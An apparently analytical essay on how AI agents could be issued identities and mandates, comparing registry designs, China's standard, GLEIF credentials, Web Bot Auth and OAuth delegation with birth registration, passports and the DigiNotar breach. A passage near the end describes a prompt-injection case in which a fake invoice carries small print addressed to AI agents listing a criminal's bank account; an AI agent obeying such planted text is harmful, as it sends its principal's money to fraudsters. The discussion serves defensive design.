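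The Church's registers also gave the Treasury a convenient way to collect a tax. From October 1783, every baptism, marriage and burial entered in the register carried a duty of threepence. The clergyman collected it and kept a tenth, and paupers paid nothing. Many registers show a rush of baptisms in the last weeks before the tax began and a jump in the number of "pauper" families afterwards. This is good evidence that people avoided the tax, but weaker evidence that they avoided the register, because families that stayed away left no entry to count and baptisms were already falling behind births in the growing towns. Parliament repealed the duty in 1794.

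The 1836 Act gave the work to civil registrars, who recorded births regardless of the parents' religion. The Dissenters' registry closed within months of the change, which is probably the clearest sign that the new certificates met the need. But the new registers had gaps for decades, partly because registrars had to find the births themselves. Parents had no general duty to report a birth until a law of 1874.

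An issuer tends to record whatever it needs for its own work, as the Church did when it recorded baptisms. If a few large AI companies issued the identities that banks and shops accept, they would probably record customer accounts. Somebody running an open model on a home computer would then, like the Baptists, have good records that nobody else had to accept.

### Records that rest on other records

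Later identity documents depend on the first one. A first-time applicant for a British passport sends in a birth certificate, and somebody who knows the applicant vouches for the photograph. The passport office is relying on a registrar who recorded what a parent said, perhaps forty years earlier, and on a person its staff have never met. Birth certificates now carry a warning that they are not evidence of identity, because anyone can buy a copy of anyone else's.

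In 1974 the British MP John Stonehouse showed how easily this could be exploited. He bought a copy of the birth certificate of Joseph Markham, a constituent who had died, applied for a passport in Markham's name and forged another MP's signature to vouch for the photograph. The passport office issued a genuine passport. Stonehouse left a pile of clothes on a beach in Miami and flew out under Markham's name. The birth certificate was also accurate. The only false part was the claim that it belonged to the man in the photograph, which more careful printing of the passport could not have corrected.

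Where there is no birth record, officials rely on testimony, and one accepted story can support many later documents. The San Francisco earthquake and fire of 1906 destroyed the city's birth records when American law barred most immigrants from China. Many Chinese men then testified that they had been born in the city. Once officials accepted a man as a citizen, they also had to accept his China-born children as citizens, so he could report sons who didn't exist and sell their places to other families. The "paper sons" who took these places then acquired genuine documents of their own.

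An agent's credential comes at the end of a similar chain. Suppose a deployer opens an account for anyone with an email address, then signs a token for that customer's agent. Nobody can forge the signature, but it shows only that the customer once had access to that address. If the agent starts ten sub-agents, their tokens have the same weakness. The strength of an agent's identity therefore depends less on the cryptography than on who made the first check and what they looked at.

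### Who could issue an agent's identity

A state can link an agent to a person or company it already has on record, and it can prosecute people who lie to it. Estonia plans to have the state issue its agent code. But agents deal across borders far more casually than people do. A shop in Brazil has no obvious reason to accept an Estonian code, or any way to check one, until the two countries agree on how. And if a state's registration office is slow or hostile, its residents can't use another state's instead.

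The deployer knows much more about the agent itself. It chose the model, wrote the instructions and can see when a new session starts, so it can issue an identifier in milliseconds. It can also stop the agent. But a deployer that issues its own identities is vouching for its own product, and a customer who has a dispute with the company could lose the agent's identity along with the account. The model's developer is less able to issue anything beyond the model's version number, because it may not know who is running a copy. If the model's weights are downloadable, it usually can't find out.

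Private registrars could compete for customers under a common authority, much as companies now sell internet domain names. Customers could leave a bad registrar, and the authority could expel it. Competition would probably make registration cheap and quick, but it might also make registrars careless, because most customers gain nothing from being questioned closely.

Another possibility is to rely on organisations that already certify companies. They have established that a firm exists and who may sign for it, and a bank that wants to be able to sue someone needs that information. However, a company's certificate contains nothing about how its agent behaves, and most private individuals have no such certificate. Any false entry in the company register also carries over into the agent's identity.

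Finally, an agent's owner can generate a cryptographic key and use it as the identity without anyone's permission. This is free and open to everyone. A website can then confirm that it is dealing with the holder of the same key as last week, which is enough for many purposes. But one person can generate a million keys in an afternoon and discard any that acquire a bad reputation, as the mass registrations on public blockchains suggest.

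These issuers can share the work, since each can confirm different facts. A state can confirm that a principal exists, a deployer can report which model is running, and only the principal can say what the agent may spend. Three recent designs divide the work quite differently.

### One device, one identity

*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) models its registry on the domain name system. A governance authority sets the rules and accredits the other participants. A single registry operator keeps the master list. Competing registrars deal with the agents, checking their evidence and issuing their credentials. In an earlier version from May, Drake called the registry "a birth certificate office, not a police department".

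The design's main aim is to stop one person from posing as thousands, which security engineers call a Sybil attack. At its top two tiers, each identity needs a physical device of its own. A company enrolling an agent on one of its servers would go through roughly these steps:

1. The server contains a security chip called a TPM, with a built-in key that the manufacturer has certified. The registrar checks the manufacturer's certificate against an approved list.
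2. The registrar sends a challenge that only this chip can answer. In answering, the chip creates a second key inside itself, which the agent will use for everyday signing.
3. The registrar computes a fingerprint of the built-in key and sends it to the registry operator, who refuses the enrolment if the fingerprint already belongs to another identity.
4. If the fingerprint is new, the operator assigns a random identifier of twenty consonants, which nobody will ever reuse.

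The other high tier works similarly, with a smart card or security token. The next tiers down are for keys held in a secure enclave or by a cloud provider, and the bottom tier is for ordinary software keys. Agents in these lower tiers can still register, but their identifiers don't show that anybody had to acquire another device.

Device-backed identities would make fraud more expensive. If a suitable token costs about $50, a thousand false agents would cost $50,000 instead of nothing. That may deter a spammer, but it would do little to deter someone stealing millions. Honest users would pay the same price, so the imaginary country in the previous section would need $325 million worth of tokens for its 6.5 million standing agents. In practice, most agents on rented cloud servers would end up in the tier for cloud-held keys.

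The May version allowed several registry operators. The October version allows only one, because the same chip could get an identity from each of two independent lists. Drake acknowledges that this concentrates risk, and relies on backup copies held by a third party and on the authority's power to replace the operator. Registrars can still compete because they all consult the same list.

The design does much less to establish who is responsible for an agent. Its central record leaves out the operator's contact details, and a human operator is optional. A registrar may collect those details, or be obliged to, but the architecture doesn't require it. Someone cheated by an agent could learn that the same agent had cheated three other people and still have nobody to claim compensation from. To serve the liability purposes Hadfield and colleagues have in mind, a registrar would have to add a verified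 legal person to each enrolment.

The proposal is also far from being a working institution. It is an individual Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit, and the IETF has not adopted it. The governance authority doesn't exist yet. Drake runs the registrar, the trial registry and both of the services listed as accepting its credentials. As of late October, the trial registrar still used an older method for the chip check, and the new method had run on only four chips.

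### China's identity codes

On 26 June 2026 China's market regulator released GB/Z 185-2026, a national standard for connecting AI agents. *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) reports that the standard is meant to create a unified identity framework for all AI agents. Two of the standard's seven parts deal with identity codes and identity management.

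According to an official explanation, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026), "identity registration service providers" allocate the codes. A provider verifies the agent, then opens an account for it, assigns it a unique code and issues credentials. The provider can later update, suspend, reactivate or revoke the registration, whereas under Drake's design nobody may cancel an identity against its holder's wishes. Two agents must authenticate each other before they interact.

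The ministry doesn't name the providers or explain who chooses them. This matters because a body that can suspend an agent's registration can shut it out of every service that requires a code. The ministry also doesn't explain how providers should tell one agent from another when thousands of copies are running. China's numbering of humanoid robots avoids that difficulty because each robot is a separate physical machine that an inspector can identify. Xinhua's *China rolls out "digital ID" system to regulate booming humanoid robot sector* (2026) describes how each robot gets a 29-digit code.

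The agent standard is voluntary for now. The letters GB/Z mark it as a guiding technical document. But officials plan to make the identity code standards mandatory once pilot organisations have tested them, according to *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* by SESEC, an office that follows Chinese standards for European standards bodies. SESEC warns that every agent operating in China may then need a code in the Chinese format.

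The pilots have started. Yicai's *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026), citing the state broadcaster, reports that a ceremony in Beijing in July marked the first batch of more than 2,000 codes for agents in key industries. At that scale, the codes most likely identify deployed products, and a provider could have checked each one by hand. This batch doesn't show what would happen if every household's agents needed a code.

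### Mandates from a company's own officers

The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) oversees the LEI, a 20-character code that identifies companies and other organisations. Regulators created the system after they struggled during the 2008 financial crisis to work out which firms owed what to whom. A newer digital version, the vLEI, lets a company prove cryptographically who it is and who may act for it.

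GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026), a working paper that doesn't represent the foundation's official position, proposes extending this chain by one link, an Agent Mandate Credential. In the paper's example, a chief financial officer holds a credential showing that role at the company. The officer issues a mandate that lets a treasury agent move money between currencies up to a set limit and for a set period. When the agent sends an instruction, it attaches the whole chain, from the company's LEI through the officer's role to the mandate. The payment provider checks each link, confirms that nobody has revoked the mandate and checks that the transaction is within the limits. The agent never handles the company's bank passwords.

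The working paper considers three possible issuers of the credentials that describe an agent's set-up and authority, and favours the last: the cloud provider that hosts the agent, an outside attestation service, or the organisation that uses it. If the organisation is the issuer, the chain ends in a legal entity that a court can find, whereas with a cloud provider it might end in a customer account on a platform, and the relying party would have to establish who the provider was and why it should be believed. Waiting for an outside body to approve each agent would also be impractical, because companies may create agents for a single task and discard them an hour later.

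GLEIF goes further and doubts that agents need a universal identity yet, because agreeing on what that identity refers to could take years. It suggests that in the meantime it may be enough to control who directs an agent and what the agent may do. This is persuasive for the treasury agent. The payment provider mostly wants to know whether the company will stand behind the transfer, and the officer's signature settles that without anyone having to decide what an agent is.

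The scheme works less well for facts that the company has an interest in misstating. A finance chief can grant authority over the company's money because the officer holds that authority. But the company's statement that its agent is well tested is only a claim, and if it repeats what the cloud provider reported, the company's signature adds no evidence. The scheme also leaves out most consumers, since a private person booking a holiday can't get an LEI. Nobody has defined the credential's exact format or a standard way for payment providers to check it, and the paper leaves open whether an agent could pass part of its mandate to a sub-agent.

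### What one bad issuer can do

The web already has a large system of competing identity issuers, and in 2011 one of them failed badly. When a browser connects to a bank or an email service, it checks a certificate of the site's identity, issued by a company called a certificate authority. Browsers at the time trusted hundreds of these authorities equally, so any one of them could issue a certificate for any website.

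DigiNotar was a small Dutch certificate authority whose customers included the Dutch government. In the summer of 2011 an intruder broke into its systems and issued at least 531 false certificates, including one for Google. DigiNotar noticed in July and cancelled the false certificates it could find, but it missed the one for Google and did not tell the public. In late August a Gmail user in Iran reported a warning from the Chrome browser, which carried a list of the issuers that Google used. By then, according to the security firm Fox-IT, about 300,000 internet addresses had encountered the false Google certificate, almost all of them in Iran. Whoever held the certificate could have read those users' email.

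Google had never been DigiNotar's customer. Choosing a careful certificate authority didn't protect it, because browsers also accepted certificates from careless ones. If shops and banks trusted every issuer of agent identities equally, a criminal could use the weakest issuer to impersonate an agent registered with any other.

Drake's design handles this part of the problem well by requiring the relying party, before accepting a credential, to ask the central registry which registrar currently serves that agent and to reject a credential from any other. An intruder at one registrar could therefore impersonate only that registrar's agents. But the intruder could also enrol agents that don't exist. A registrar that invents device fingerprints can pass off software keys as hardware keys, and Drake concedes that the central list can't detect this as long as the fingerprints are new. GLEIF's chain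 has a similar weakness, because an intruder at an approved issuer could presumably create a credential for a real company and give it to a stranger.

The web's eventual remedy was to record certificates publicly. For its Chrome browser, Google now expects certificate authorities to enter new certificates in public logs, where it can also look for certificates in its own name that it never ordered. A company could check a public log of agent mandates in the same way. The log would need to disguise individuals' identities, or it would become a public list of who uses which agents.

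### Who checks the issuer

Every candidate has some reason to do the job badly, even without an intruder.

| Issuer | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|
| State | It may want the register for other purposes, and it often decides complaints against itself |
| Deployer | It wants websites to accept its agents and would rather not publicise their failures |
| Competing registrar | It earns money by enrolling agents and can lose customers to a laxer rival |
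| Company certifier | Its income comes from the companies it checks |
| Owner of a self-issued key | It gains from a clean record and can create a new one at any time |

The details of how an issuer is paid can matter as much as the type of institution it is. England's first civil registrars received a fee for each entry, which rewarded them for seeking out births but would equally have rewarded them for inventing them. In Drake's system, basic enrolment is free and registrars can charge for memorable names. This removes a barrier for poor users, but registrars earn nothing directly from careful checking.

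The people who write the rules have interests too. Ma reports in *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布* that Huawei and the software company Inspur helped to draft China's standard and were also among the first to pilot the protocol. GLEIF's proposal would give companies a new reason to buy LEIs, and the contributors to its paper include a firm whose product for controlling agents is used as an example in the paper. These interests don't make the designs wrong, and companies that build agents know things that regulators don't. But the interests are a reason to have somebody else decide who gets accredited.

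Accreditation works only if the authority is prepared to withdraw it, and that gets harder as an issuer grows. Browser makers removed DigiNotar within days of the discovery, but so many Dutch public services depended on its certificates that Microsoft delayed the change in the Netherlands at the government's request. Google lost confidence in Symantec, a far larger issuer, in 2017 and took more than a year to phase out its old certificates. An agent register could make expulsion less disruptive by letting agents move to another registrar and keep their identifiers, as Drake proposes. The agents would still have no valid credentials until they moved, so somebody would have to warn their owners.

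Audits help, but how much depends on what the auditor checks. DigiNotar had passed an audit against a European standard for certificate issuers, yet Fox-IT then found that the company's critical servers shared one network domain, had a weak password and lacked antivirus software. An auditor of agent registrars could do better by trying to enrol a fictitious company, or by picking a hundred entries at random and asking to see the evidence behind each. The second test would also catch an honest registrar whose staff approved everything out of habit.

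Issuers can also be held liable for mistakes that an auditor misses. Under European Union rules adopted in 2014, officially approved issuers of electronic signatures and certificates must pay for harm they cause through negligence, and the law presumes they were negligent unless they prove otherwise. That presumption suits agent registration well, because the registrar has a record of what it checked and the victim can't see it. A registrar that enrolled a fraudster's agent after checking only an email address would have to explain why that was enough. But a victim can only collect from a registrar that still has money, and DigiNotar was bankrupt about three weeks after the false Google certificate came to light. An agent register would therefore need to make registrars carry insurance or post a bond before they enrolled anyone.

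## Checking an agent's identity and authority when it acts

Someone other than the rightful holder may use a credential even if the issuer did everything right. The relying party therefore has to check who is presenting it, and for passports that check was weak for a long time.

### Tying passports to their holders

American passports of the nineteenth century described the holder's height, forehead, nose, chin and complexion in words. Such a description could fit many men, so one man could have travelled on another's passport. In August 1914 Carl Hans Lody, a German naval reservist, travelled to Britain on a genuine American passport in the name of Charles Inglis to spy on the Royal Navy. The passport had no photograph and Lody spoke English with an American accent, so officials had little evidence that he was not Inglis.

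By the end of that year the United States required photographs, and Britain followed in 1915. A photograph made it much harder for a stranger to use a lost or stolen passport. But forgers could peel off one picture and glue on another, so passport offices began stamping across the edge of the photograph, then laminating it, and eventually printing it into the page.

In the 2000s the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets passport standards, added rules for passport chips. The chip holds the printed details and a digital copy of the photograph, and the issuing state signs this data cryptographically. If a forger changes the photograph, the signature no longer matches. But this check works only if border officers know which signing keys belong to which states. In 2008 the researcher Jeroen van Beek, working with The Times, altered copies of passport chips,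 signed them with home-made keys and got standard reader software to accept them. At the time, few countries shared their keys through ICAO's directory.

An exact copy of a passport chip has the same valid signature as the original. Many passports therefore also contain a secret key that never leaves the chip, and the chip uses it to answer a fresh challenge from each reader.

None of this helps when the state has signed the wrong details. John Stonehouse's passport in a dead man's name would have had a valid chip. In 2018 the German activist group Peng! obtained a real passport with a photograph that blended one activist's face with that of Federica Mogherini, then the EU's foreign policy chief. Officers can also mistake a lookalike for the passport's holder. In a 2014 experiment led by the psychologist David White, Australian passport officers compared photographs with people standing in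 front of them. They accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else, and did no better than students.

An officer checking a passport can compare the photo with the traveller's face, but an agent has no face to compare. If two programs hold the same key, a website can't tell from the key which of them is calling, so an agent's credential depends almost entirely on keeping the key secret.

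### A signed request, step by step

A computer can generate a key pair, two very large numbers that are mathematically related. The owner keeps the private key secret and uses it to produce signatures. Others can use the public key to check those signatures but not to produce them, so the owner can safely publish it.

Suppose a translator lets an agent pay small invoices, up to a limit of €100. When the agent wants to pay a printer, a well-designed system would go through these steps:

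1. The agent writes a request to pay the printer €70 for a particular invoice.
2. The agent's software feeds the request and the private key into a calculation. The result is the signature, a string of characters that it attaches to the request.
3. The payment company fetches the matching public key from the place where the agent's operator publishes it, and checks the signature against both the key and the request. If somebody has changed €70 to €700 on the way, the check fails.
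4. The payment company reads the mandate, which the translator approved earlier. It checks that the mandate is genuine, names this agent and covers this kind of payment on this date.
5. It checks that the translator hasn't withdrawn the mandate and that the payment fits within what is left of the limit.

The first three steps establish which agent is asking, and the last two establish whether it may have what it asks for. In *Digital Identity for Agentic Systems*, Glover criticizes companies' current systems for conflating these two checks. They can confirm that a program may connect, but not that a specific action is appropriate. In one example, an insurer's agent notifies a reinsurer's agent of a large claim. Before the reinsurer accepts liability, it needs to know that the message came from the insurer and that the insurer's agent was acting within its authority.

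### Signed web requests

Web Bot Auth is a protocol for checking an agent's identity, but not its authority. Websites now recognise a bot mainly by the name it gives and the internet address it comes from. Anybody can copy the name, and an agent on rented cloud servers uses addresses that belong to the cloud company. Signed requests let a site establish which service is calling without "taking the sender's word for it" (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Web Bot Auth*).

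In the current draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), each request carries a signature, a note of what the signature covers and when it expires, and the web address where the operator publishes its public keys. The website fetches the keys from that address, or uses a saved copy, and checks the signature. The address is the agent's identifier, so websites can still recognise the agent after the operator changes its keys.

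The website has to check, on every request, that the key belongs to the address the request claims. Otherwise a fraudster could publish a key at their own address, wait for the website to save it, and then use it to sign a request that claims a well-known company's address. The website would accept the saved key and attribute the request to the company. The company couldn't stop this by changing its own keys, because the website would not have checked them. Van Beek's altered passports were accepted because of a similar gap in checking.

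The draft also lets an agent sign little more than the website's name and the key address. Anyone who captured such a request, for example from a server's logs, could reuse its signature on any page of the same site, with different contents, until the signature expired. The recommended maximum lifetime is 24 hours. An agent can also sign the exact page and a fingerprint of the contents, but Meunier and Major leave this optional because most bots only read pages. Signing both should probably be compulsory for payments, because otherwise the third step in the translator's example would not catch the change from €70 to €700.

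The protocol doesn't carry a mandate or authenticate the user. Meunier and Major warn that a key tied to one person would make that person easy to track, and suggest tying keys to a company, role or service instead. A travel site would therefore learn whose service the agent came from, but not which customer had sent it.

The September 2026 draft is the first that the IETF's Web Bot Auth working group has published as its own, and it is not yet a standard. Companies already use the protocol, though often for only part of their traffic. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports, based on findings by the security firm DataDome, that Meta began signing some requests from its Muse agent around 12 October without announcing it. By the end of the month few Muse requests were signed, so a website that blocked every unsigned one would have turned away mostly real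 Muse agents.

### Access tokens and chains of agents

OAuth deals more with an agent's authority than its identity. The user approves the agent's request for access, and an authorisation server gives the agent an access token to present each time it uses that access. A token might let an agent read a calendar for an hour but not change it.

Many of these are bearer tokens, which Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, compares to cash, because in many systems a thief can use a stolen one as easily as its owner can. An agent that copies its token into a log file gives its authority to everyone who can read the file. DPoP, an addition to OAuth that became a standard in 2023, ties the token to a private key, so that a thief would need both, but key-bound tokens have not become the norm. On 14 September the OAuth working group discussed another way to tie tokens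 to keys, using the type of signature that Web Bot Auth uses. On 3 December, Shekh-Yusef (2026), in *Cal for adoption*, asked the group whether to adopt a draft that would give authorisation servers a standard way to announce that they require DPoP.

*Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) describes how an app can get a token for another company's service through a sign-in provider that the service already trusts. An employee's agent could then use an outside service with the employer's existing login system.

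Checking identity and authority is harder when agents pass work along a chain. An OAuth standard called token exchange can already produce a token that names every agent in the chain. In *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out that this token leaves out the limits that applied at each handover. The authorisation server also writes the record without cryptographic confirmation from the agent that passed on the work. They propose adding an entry for every handover.

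*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Krishnan, Lopez and Addepalli, 2026) finds that OAuth also lacks common rules for extending and checking a chain of agents, so two companies could handle the same chain differently. It proposes six formats, three of which let a recipient verify the agents in the chain. In the other three, the agents are only declared. Within each group, the formats differ in how much of the chain the recipient sees.

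These parts are at very different stages, according to the drafts and the IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth)* page:

| Part | What it would do for an agent | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 and token exchange | Grant limited access and pass it on | Published standards |
| DPoP | Tie a token to a key | Published standard |
| Identity chaining | Carry identity and permissions between organisations | IETF-wide last call began in April 2026 |
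| Transaction tokens | Carry the details of one request through a company's internal services | In the working group's last call |
| Cross-company tokens (Parecki and colleagues) | Reach an outside service through a shared sign-in provider | Working-group draft, May 2026 |
| Web Bot Auth | Sign web requests | First working-group draft, September 2026 |
| Records of delegation (Liu and colleagues, Krishnan and colleagues) | Show who passed authority to whom | Individual proposals, June 2026 |

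Participants at the IETF's November 2026 meeting in San Francisco were still dealing with basic questions. Flanagan, who attended, asks what a service needs to know when a sub-agent contacts it, and expects that deciding what information to send will be at least as hard as building the means to send it. A separate session looked at how to record delegation between agents. The organisers had asked for one earlier in the year, but the IETF declined the request in July (Kühlewind, 2026, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*). The November agenda ruled out presentations of draft solutions and set aside half an hour to discuss what a working group should cover.

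The number of proposals may be slowing progress. In the IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026), George Fletcher asks how the OAuth group should choose among the drafts about AI, because there is "too much for one person to read".

### Two invoices and a €100 limit

The translator's agent starts a sub-agent to deal with the post, and the sub-agent finds two genuine invoices for €70, one from the printer and one from a courier. Every signature is valid, the sub-agent's token lists both agents in the right order, and the mandate is still in force. The translator pays out €140 if the €100 limit applies to each payment, but only €70 if it applies to the total.

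| Limit counted per | One sub-agent pays both | Two sub-agents pay one each |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Both pass: €140 | Both pass: €140 |
| Agent | Second fails: €70 | Both pass: €140 |
| Principal | Second fails: €70 | Second fails: €70 |

A limit per payment compares €70 with €100 twice and approves both. It would approve a hundred more such invoices in the same way.

If the spending limit applies to each agent, the payment company keeps a running total for each sub-agent. When one sub-agent handles both invoices, the second would take its total to €140, so the company refuses it. But if the main agent gives each invoice to a separate sub-agent, both payments pass, because each sub-agent has spent only €70. This can happen without anyone cheating, because starting a new sub-agent for each task is an ordinary way to organise the work.

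A limit per principal adds up everything the translator's agents spend, so the second payment fails whichever agent makes it. This can be too strict if the translator also has a shopping agent with a separate €100, because the groceries would use up the money for invoices. Counting spending per mandate avoids that and gives the same result as the bottom row of the table.

Requiring that no sub-agent gets more authority than the agent that started it does not keep the sub-agents' total spending within that agent's limit. If an agent with a €100 limit gives two sub-agents €100 each, both obey the rule, but together they can spend €200, and each further sub-agent can add another €100. To keep the total within its limit, the agent has to divide the money, say €70 for one sub-agent and €30 for the other. Payment companies can then check each share without consulting one another. However, the last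 €30 may be left with a sub-agent that doesn't need it while another is €10 short.

Sub-agents can use the money more freely if all their spending counts toward one running total, but somebody has to keep that total up to date. If the two invoices go through different payment companies in the same second, each company may see that the translator has spent nothing and approve the payment. To prevent this, both companies would have to reserve the money in a shared record before paying. A token can't replace that record because it can state the limit but can't show what other sub-agents spend after it is issued.

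Both invoices are genuine, so the translator may well want to pay both. Refusing the payment protects the limit but leaves the courier unpaid, so it makes sense for the payment company to ask the translator at that point.

### What a valid signature leaves unproved

Suppose the courier's invoice is a fake, with a line of small print, addressed to AI agents, that lists a new bank account for the courier. If the sub-agent believes this, it will send €70 to the criminal in a correctly signed request within the limit. Attacks on websites have often relied on running malicious code in the victim's browser. Le Hegaret (2026) explains in *W3C and the State of the Web in the AI Era*, a World Wide Web Consortium paper, that an attacker can now use ordinary text in a web page or document instead. The damage from such an attack depends on the agent's authority and on how the agent handles text from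 strangers.

The signature is still accurate, just as a passport is still accurate when someone forces its holder to travel. A mandate that listed the courier's real account number would have stopped the payment, but one that only limited the amount would not have.

A signature also can't show whether the key has been stolen, because a thief with a copy can produce the same signature. Keeping the key in a security chip, as Drake's registry design does for its top tiers, makes copying much harder, but an intruder who has taken over the computer can still use the chip to sign requests. Under Web Bot Auth, the operator can remove a stolen key from its published list, but websites may keep accepting the key until they refresh their saved copies of the list.

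A valid signature also does not show that the model behind the agent is unchanged. Some computers can measure the software as it loads and sign the result, which is better evidence than the operator's word. But many agents send their questions to a model on another company's servers. The measurement would then confirm which program sent the question but would provide no evidence about the model that answered it.

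### Limiting the action, whoever performs it

Signatures and mandates help only when an agent presents them. In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and established businesses, Loosemore (2026) warns that many agents may not. An agent that runs in the cloud can sign its requests. One that works in the customer's own browser or phone may send the same cookies, account details and device signals as the customer, so a bank can't distinguish it from an ordinary logged-in customer by those signals. Software that looks for unusual behaviour may sometimes flag clicks as probably automated, but it can't reliably determine whether the customer asked for the action. Le Hegaret reports that every major AI platform now has a browser an agent can drive, so these agents are unlikely to stay rare.

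Loosemore recommends treating a login as evidence that someone controls the account, not as proof that a human is acting. The service should check any evidence an agent carries and also add safeguards to the action itself, such as a spending cap, a new confirmation request, a receipt and a way to undo it.

Banks limited what a card could do without a new check long before AI agents existed. European Union rules let people tap a card without a PIN for up to €50 at a time, but the bank must ask for the PIN again once the taps add up to €150 or after five in a row. These limits restrain a thief as well as the owner, without anyone having to tell them apart. For online payments, the same rules tie the customer's confirmation to a particular amount and payee, so a confirmation of €70 for a courier can't be used to pay €700 to someone else.

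Each of these controls has weaknesses when an agent is involved. An agent in the customer's browser can click "yes" itself, so the confirmation request has to go somewhere the agent can't answer it, such as a phone that asks for a fingerprint. People who get twenty of these requests a day will stop reading them. An agent that manages the customer's email may file the receipt before the customer sees it. An agent can also do things that a refund can't undo, such as sending a medical record to the wrong person.

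Loosemore's briefing also includes a diagram of the checks to run on a request from an agent, and the first is "No signature, no entry." This rule is reasonable for a channel that a company has built for agents. If the company applied it to its whole website, the rule would shut out honest agents that can't yet sign their requests, but not agents that look like customers. It would also give operators a reason to disguise their agents as customers.

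A shop with logged-in customers would probably do better to start with limits on actions. The security firm HUMAN, whose June 2026 figures Le Hegaret cites, found that 79% of agent visits landed on product and search pages and only 2.3% on checkout and payment pages. The shop can therefore put its caps and confirmations at the checkout without restricting most agent traffic. If it also wants to stop one company's agents from overloading its servers, a signature is enough, because the shop doesn't need to know what each customer has authorised.

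A service has to apply the same limits to everyone it can't tell apart. If the translator's agent uses the translator's login, the bank can't set a limit of €100 for the agent and €5,000 for the translator. It has to choose one limit for both, or ask for confirmation so often that the agent saves no time. For the bank to give an agent less power than its principal, the agent needs its own credential and mandate.

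Dealings between organisations also need identification, because the other side often has no customer account to cap. Glover's reinsurer can't ask the insurer's finance director for confirmation unless it already knows who the director is and whether they have authority over the claim. For large or irreversible actions, it makes sense to use both a mandate and a fresh confirmation. The mandate shows that the company allowed this kind of transfer, and the confirmation gives somebody a chance to notice that the account number is new.

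Loosemore thinks early payment schemes show how the parts of such a system might fit together, but doesn't yet know whether the approach will work for benefits, health care, housing or complaints. In one Dutch municipality, objections to property-tax valuations rose by 400% after a company launched an AI service for filing them. People were using AI as a tool rather than sending out agents to act on their own, and a homeowner who files one objection hasn't exceeded any sensible limit. Even perfect checks of identity and mandate would not have reduced the number of objections the municipality had to read.

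## Getting agents registered without shutting people out

About 150 million children under five, roughly two in ten, have no birth registration, according to UNICEF's *Birth registration steadily increases worldwide, but 150 million children still ‘invisible’* (2024). The registered share rose only from 75% to 77% in five years. Most of the unregistered children live in sub-Saharan Africa, where coverage is 51%, although Botswana now registers every birth. Another 50 million children worldwide are registered but have no certificate to prove it.

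England reached near-complete coverage in the nineteenth century, though the penalty for not cooperating may not be the reason. *Reforming birth registration law in England and Wales?* dates compulsory registration to the 1874 law that made parents responsible for reporting births. The *Births and Deaths Registration Act, 1874*, available in the Irish Statute Book, set a penalty of up to forty shillings for refusing to answer the registrar's questions, which was more than two weeks' pay for most farm labourers.

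But most of the improvement came before the Act. Demographers' estimates, which are indirect and very approximate, suggest that registrars missed about one birth in twelve in the early 1840s and hardly any by 1880, with no sudden change after 1874. The number of registered births even fell slightly in 1875 (Annal, 2019, *1874 Registration of Births*). Annal calls it a myth that registration was ever voluntary, and cites Mary Shaw, a poor woman from Leicestershire who stood trial in January 1839 for refusing to answer a registrar who had called about her baby. Her case shows that parents had a duty to answer when a registrar asked, which is weaker than a duty to come forward. Decades of registrars visiting parents and asking about births probably increased registration more than the fine did.

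Benefits can raise registration faster than that. In Manicaland, Zimbabwe, researchers randomly assigned communities to receive cash with conditions, cash without conditions, or neither. One condition was that families register their children's births. The World Bank's *Incentives for Improving Birth Registration Coverage* (2018) reports that, compared with the control group, registration of children under five rose by 16.4 percentage points where the cash had conditions and by 1.5 points where it had none. The gap was narrower among school-age children, at 15% with conditions and 9% without, so for some families the money may have mattered more than the condition. The conditions had no effect on vaccination, according to *Acceptability of conditions in a community-led cash transfer programme*, possibly because almost every child already had the vaccines.

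National figures suggest the same but are harder to interpret. In Brazil, the share of unregistered births fell from 27.1% in 1998 to 6.7% in 2012. Bolsa Família, a large cash programme whose applicants are asked for identity documents, began in 2003, but Brazil had also made registration free. South Africa's registration rate rose from about 21% in 1992 to 84% in 2012, and the Munk School (2016) finds that on-time registration rose sharply after 1998, when the country introduced its child support grant. The end of apartheid must also explain some of the rise, since the new government wanted to record people whom the old one had neglected.

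It also helps to register children at places their parents already go. Colombia sent registry officers to the sessions where families enrolled in its cash programme, and 97.3% of participating children had birth certificates, compared with 91.7% of other children. Brazil tried paying hospitals five reais for each birth they registered, but a few years later very few maternity hospitals had a working registry office. In a rural part of Kenya, about 70% of parents in one survey had no specific reason for not registering their children. They knew what registration was for and how to do it, but hadn't found it worth the trouble.

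The closest equivalent to a maternity-ward registrar is software that registers an agent when its owner first switches it on. If registering takes one click and gives the agent access to more websites, most owners will probably do it. The World Bank review warns, however, that requiring a birth certificate for a benefit also shuts out families who can't get the certificate. Some countries ask for the parents' own birth certificates before they will register a child, so parents without certificates can't get them for their children.

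### Fingerprints at the ration shop

India sells subsidised grain to poor households through local ration shops, and for years a good deal of it went missing on the way. The state of Jharkhand required customers to prove their identity with a fingerprint. A household first had to link its ration card to at least one member's 12-digit number in Aadhaar, India's biometric ID system. To collect the grain, someone from the household then pressed a finger on the shopkeeper's machine, which checked the print against the national database.

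In *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025) tested this with the state government's help. From 132 sub-districts, home to about 15 million people, they randomly chose 87 to get the machines first. Shops there switched to fingerprints, while shops in the other 45 carried on as before. The researchers then compared the grain the government sent out with what nearly 4,000 households said they had received. The difference measures theft and other losses.

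On its own, the fingerprint check did not reduce theft. The average household received about as much food as before and spent slightly more to collect it. But the roughly 23% of households that had not linked their cards beforehand received about 10% less. That loss lowers the overall average by only 2.3%, which is easy to miss in a survey, so an official who looked only at the average would have concluded that the check was harmless.

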